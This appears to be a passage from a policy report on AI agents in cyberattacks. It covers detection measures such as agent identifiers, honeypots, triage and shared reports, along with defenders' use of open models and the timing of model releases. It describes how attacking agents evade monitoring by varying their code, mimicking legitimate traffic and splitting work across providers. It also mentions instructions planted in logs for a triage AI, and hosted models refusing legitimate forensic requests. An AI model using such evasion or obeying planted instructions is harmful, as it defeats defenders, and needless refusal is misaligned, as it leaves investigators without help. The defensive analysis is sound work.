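Even modest detection greatly reduces the unreliable agent's success, while the reliable one usually gets in before anyone notices, so detection should be especially useful against small models. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the defender responds at once. An attacker can also avoid much of the effect by making only one or two attempts on each of thousands of targets.

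Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and other organisations, argue that agents will be harder to detect than earlier automated attacks. Conventional malware repeats the same actions on every machine, so defenders can learn to recognise it. An agent can write new code for each target and vary its behaviour. Its traffic may also resemble that of legitimate agents the organisation already uses. An attacker can also divide the work among several models so that no provider sees all of it.

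They propose several ways to make agents easier to notice:

- **Agent identifiers.** Legitimate agents that connect to critical infrastructure carry a credential that the operator can verify.
- **Honeypots.** Defenders set up decoy systems that have no real use, so anyone who explores one is probably an intruder.
- **Automated triage.** AI systems sort through security alerts and pass the most serious ones to people.
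- **Shared reports.** Model providers, cloud companies and others report suspicious agents in a common format, through an international exchange.

Criminals won't give their agents honest identifiers, but if all legitimate agents have them, automated traffic without one becomes more suspicious. The operator still has to tell an unidentified agent from a person or an ordinary program, which may be difficult.

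Shared reports from model providers would help against attackers who use hosted models, as most known attackers do. The reports wouldn't reveal an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer. Honeypots and monitoring at the target can detect such an agent, because its traffic still has to cross the network. A small model that repeats failed commands may also be fairly easy to notice.

These proposals are at an early stage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that researchers know very little about how attacking agents behave in practice, and they want honeypot operators to start collecting that information. Automated triage also needs care, because an attacker might plant instructions in the logs that the AI system reads.

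### When defenders need open models

Defenders also need capable models, but hosted ones may refuse to help them. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for this reason after the July 2026 break-in. An investigator has to show a model the intruder's commands and ask what they do, and a content filter may block this because it resembles a request for help with an attack.

Local models attract businesses because they keep data private and work offline. Both also matter in an emergency, when staff may have cut the internet connection. No provider can change or withdraw a downloaded model halfway through the work. Organisations without large servers can get these benefits from a small model, though the Hugging Face case doesn't show that a small model would have been good enough.

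The same features also help attackers, and a developer who releases a dangerous model too early cannot take it back. Waiting too long deprives defenders of a useful tool for a few months, but the developer can still release it.

The case for delaying a release depends on what people can already download. If a new small model is about as capable as existing ones, releasing it helps neither attackers nor defenders much, so a delay would achieve little. If it is far better at hacking than anything else that runs on a workstation, it could help both sides a great deal, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

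During the wait, the developer can give trusted defenders early access. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is probably too short for this, given how slowly maintainers fix reported flaws. Early access also tends to favour large organisations, and a small water utility is unlikely to get it. The companies that make the utility's controllers and remote-access software could get it. They could then fix flaws for all their customers before the weights become public, though the utility would still have to install the fixes.
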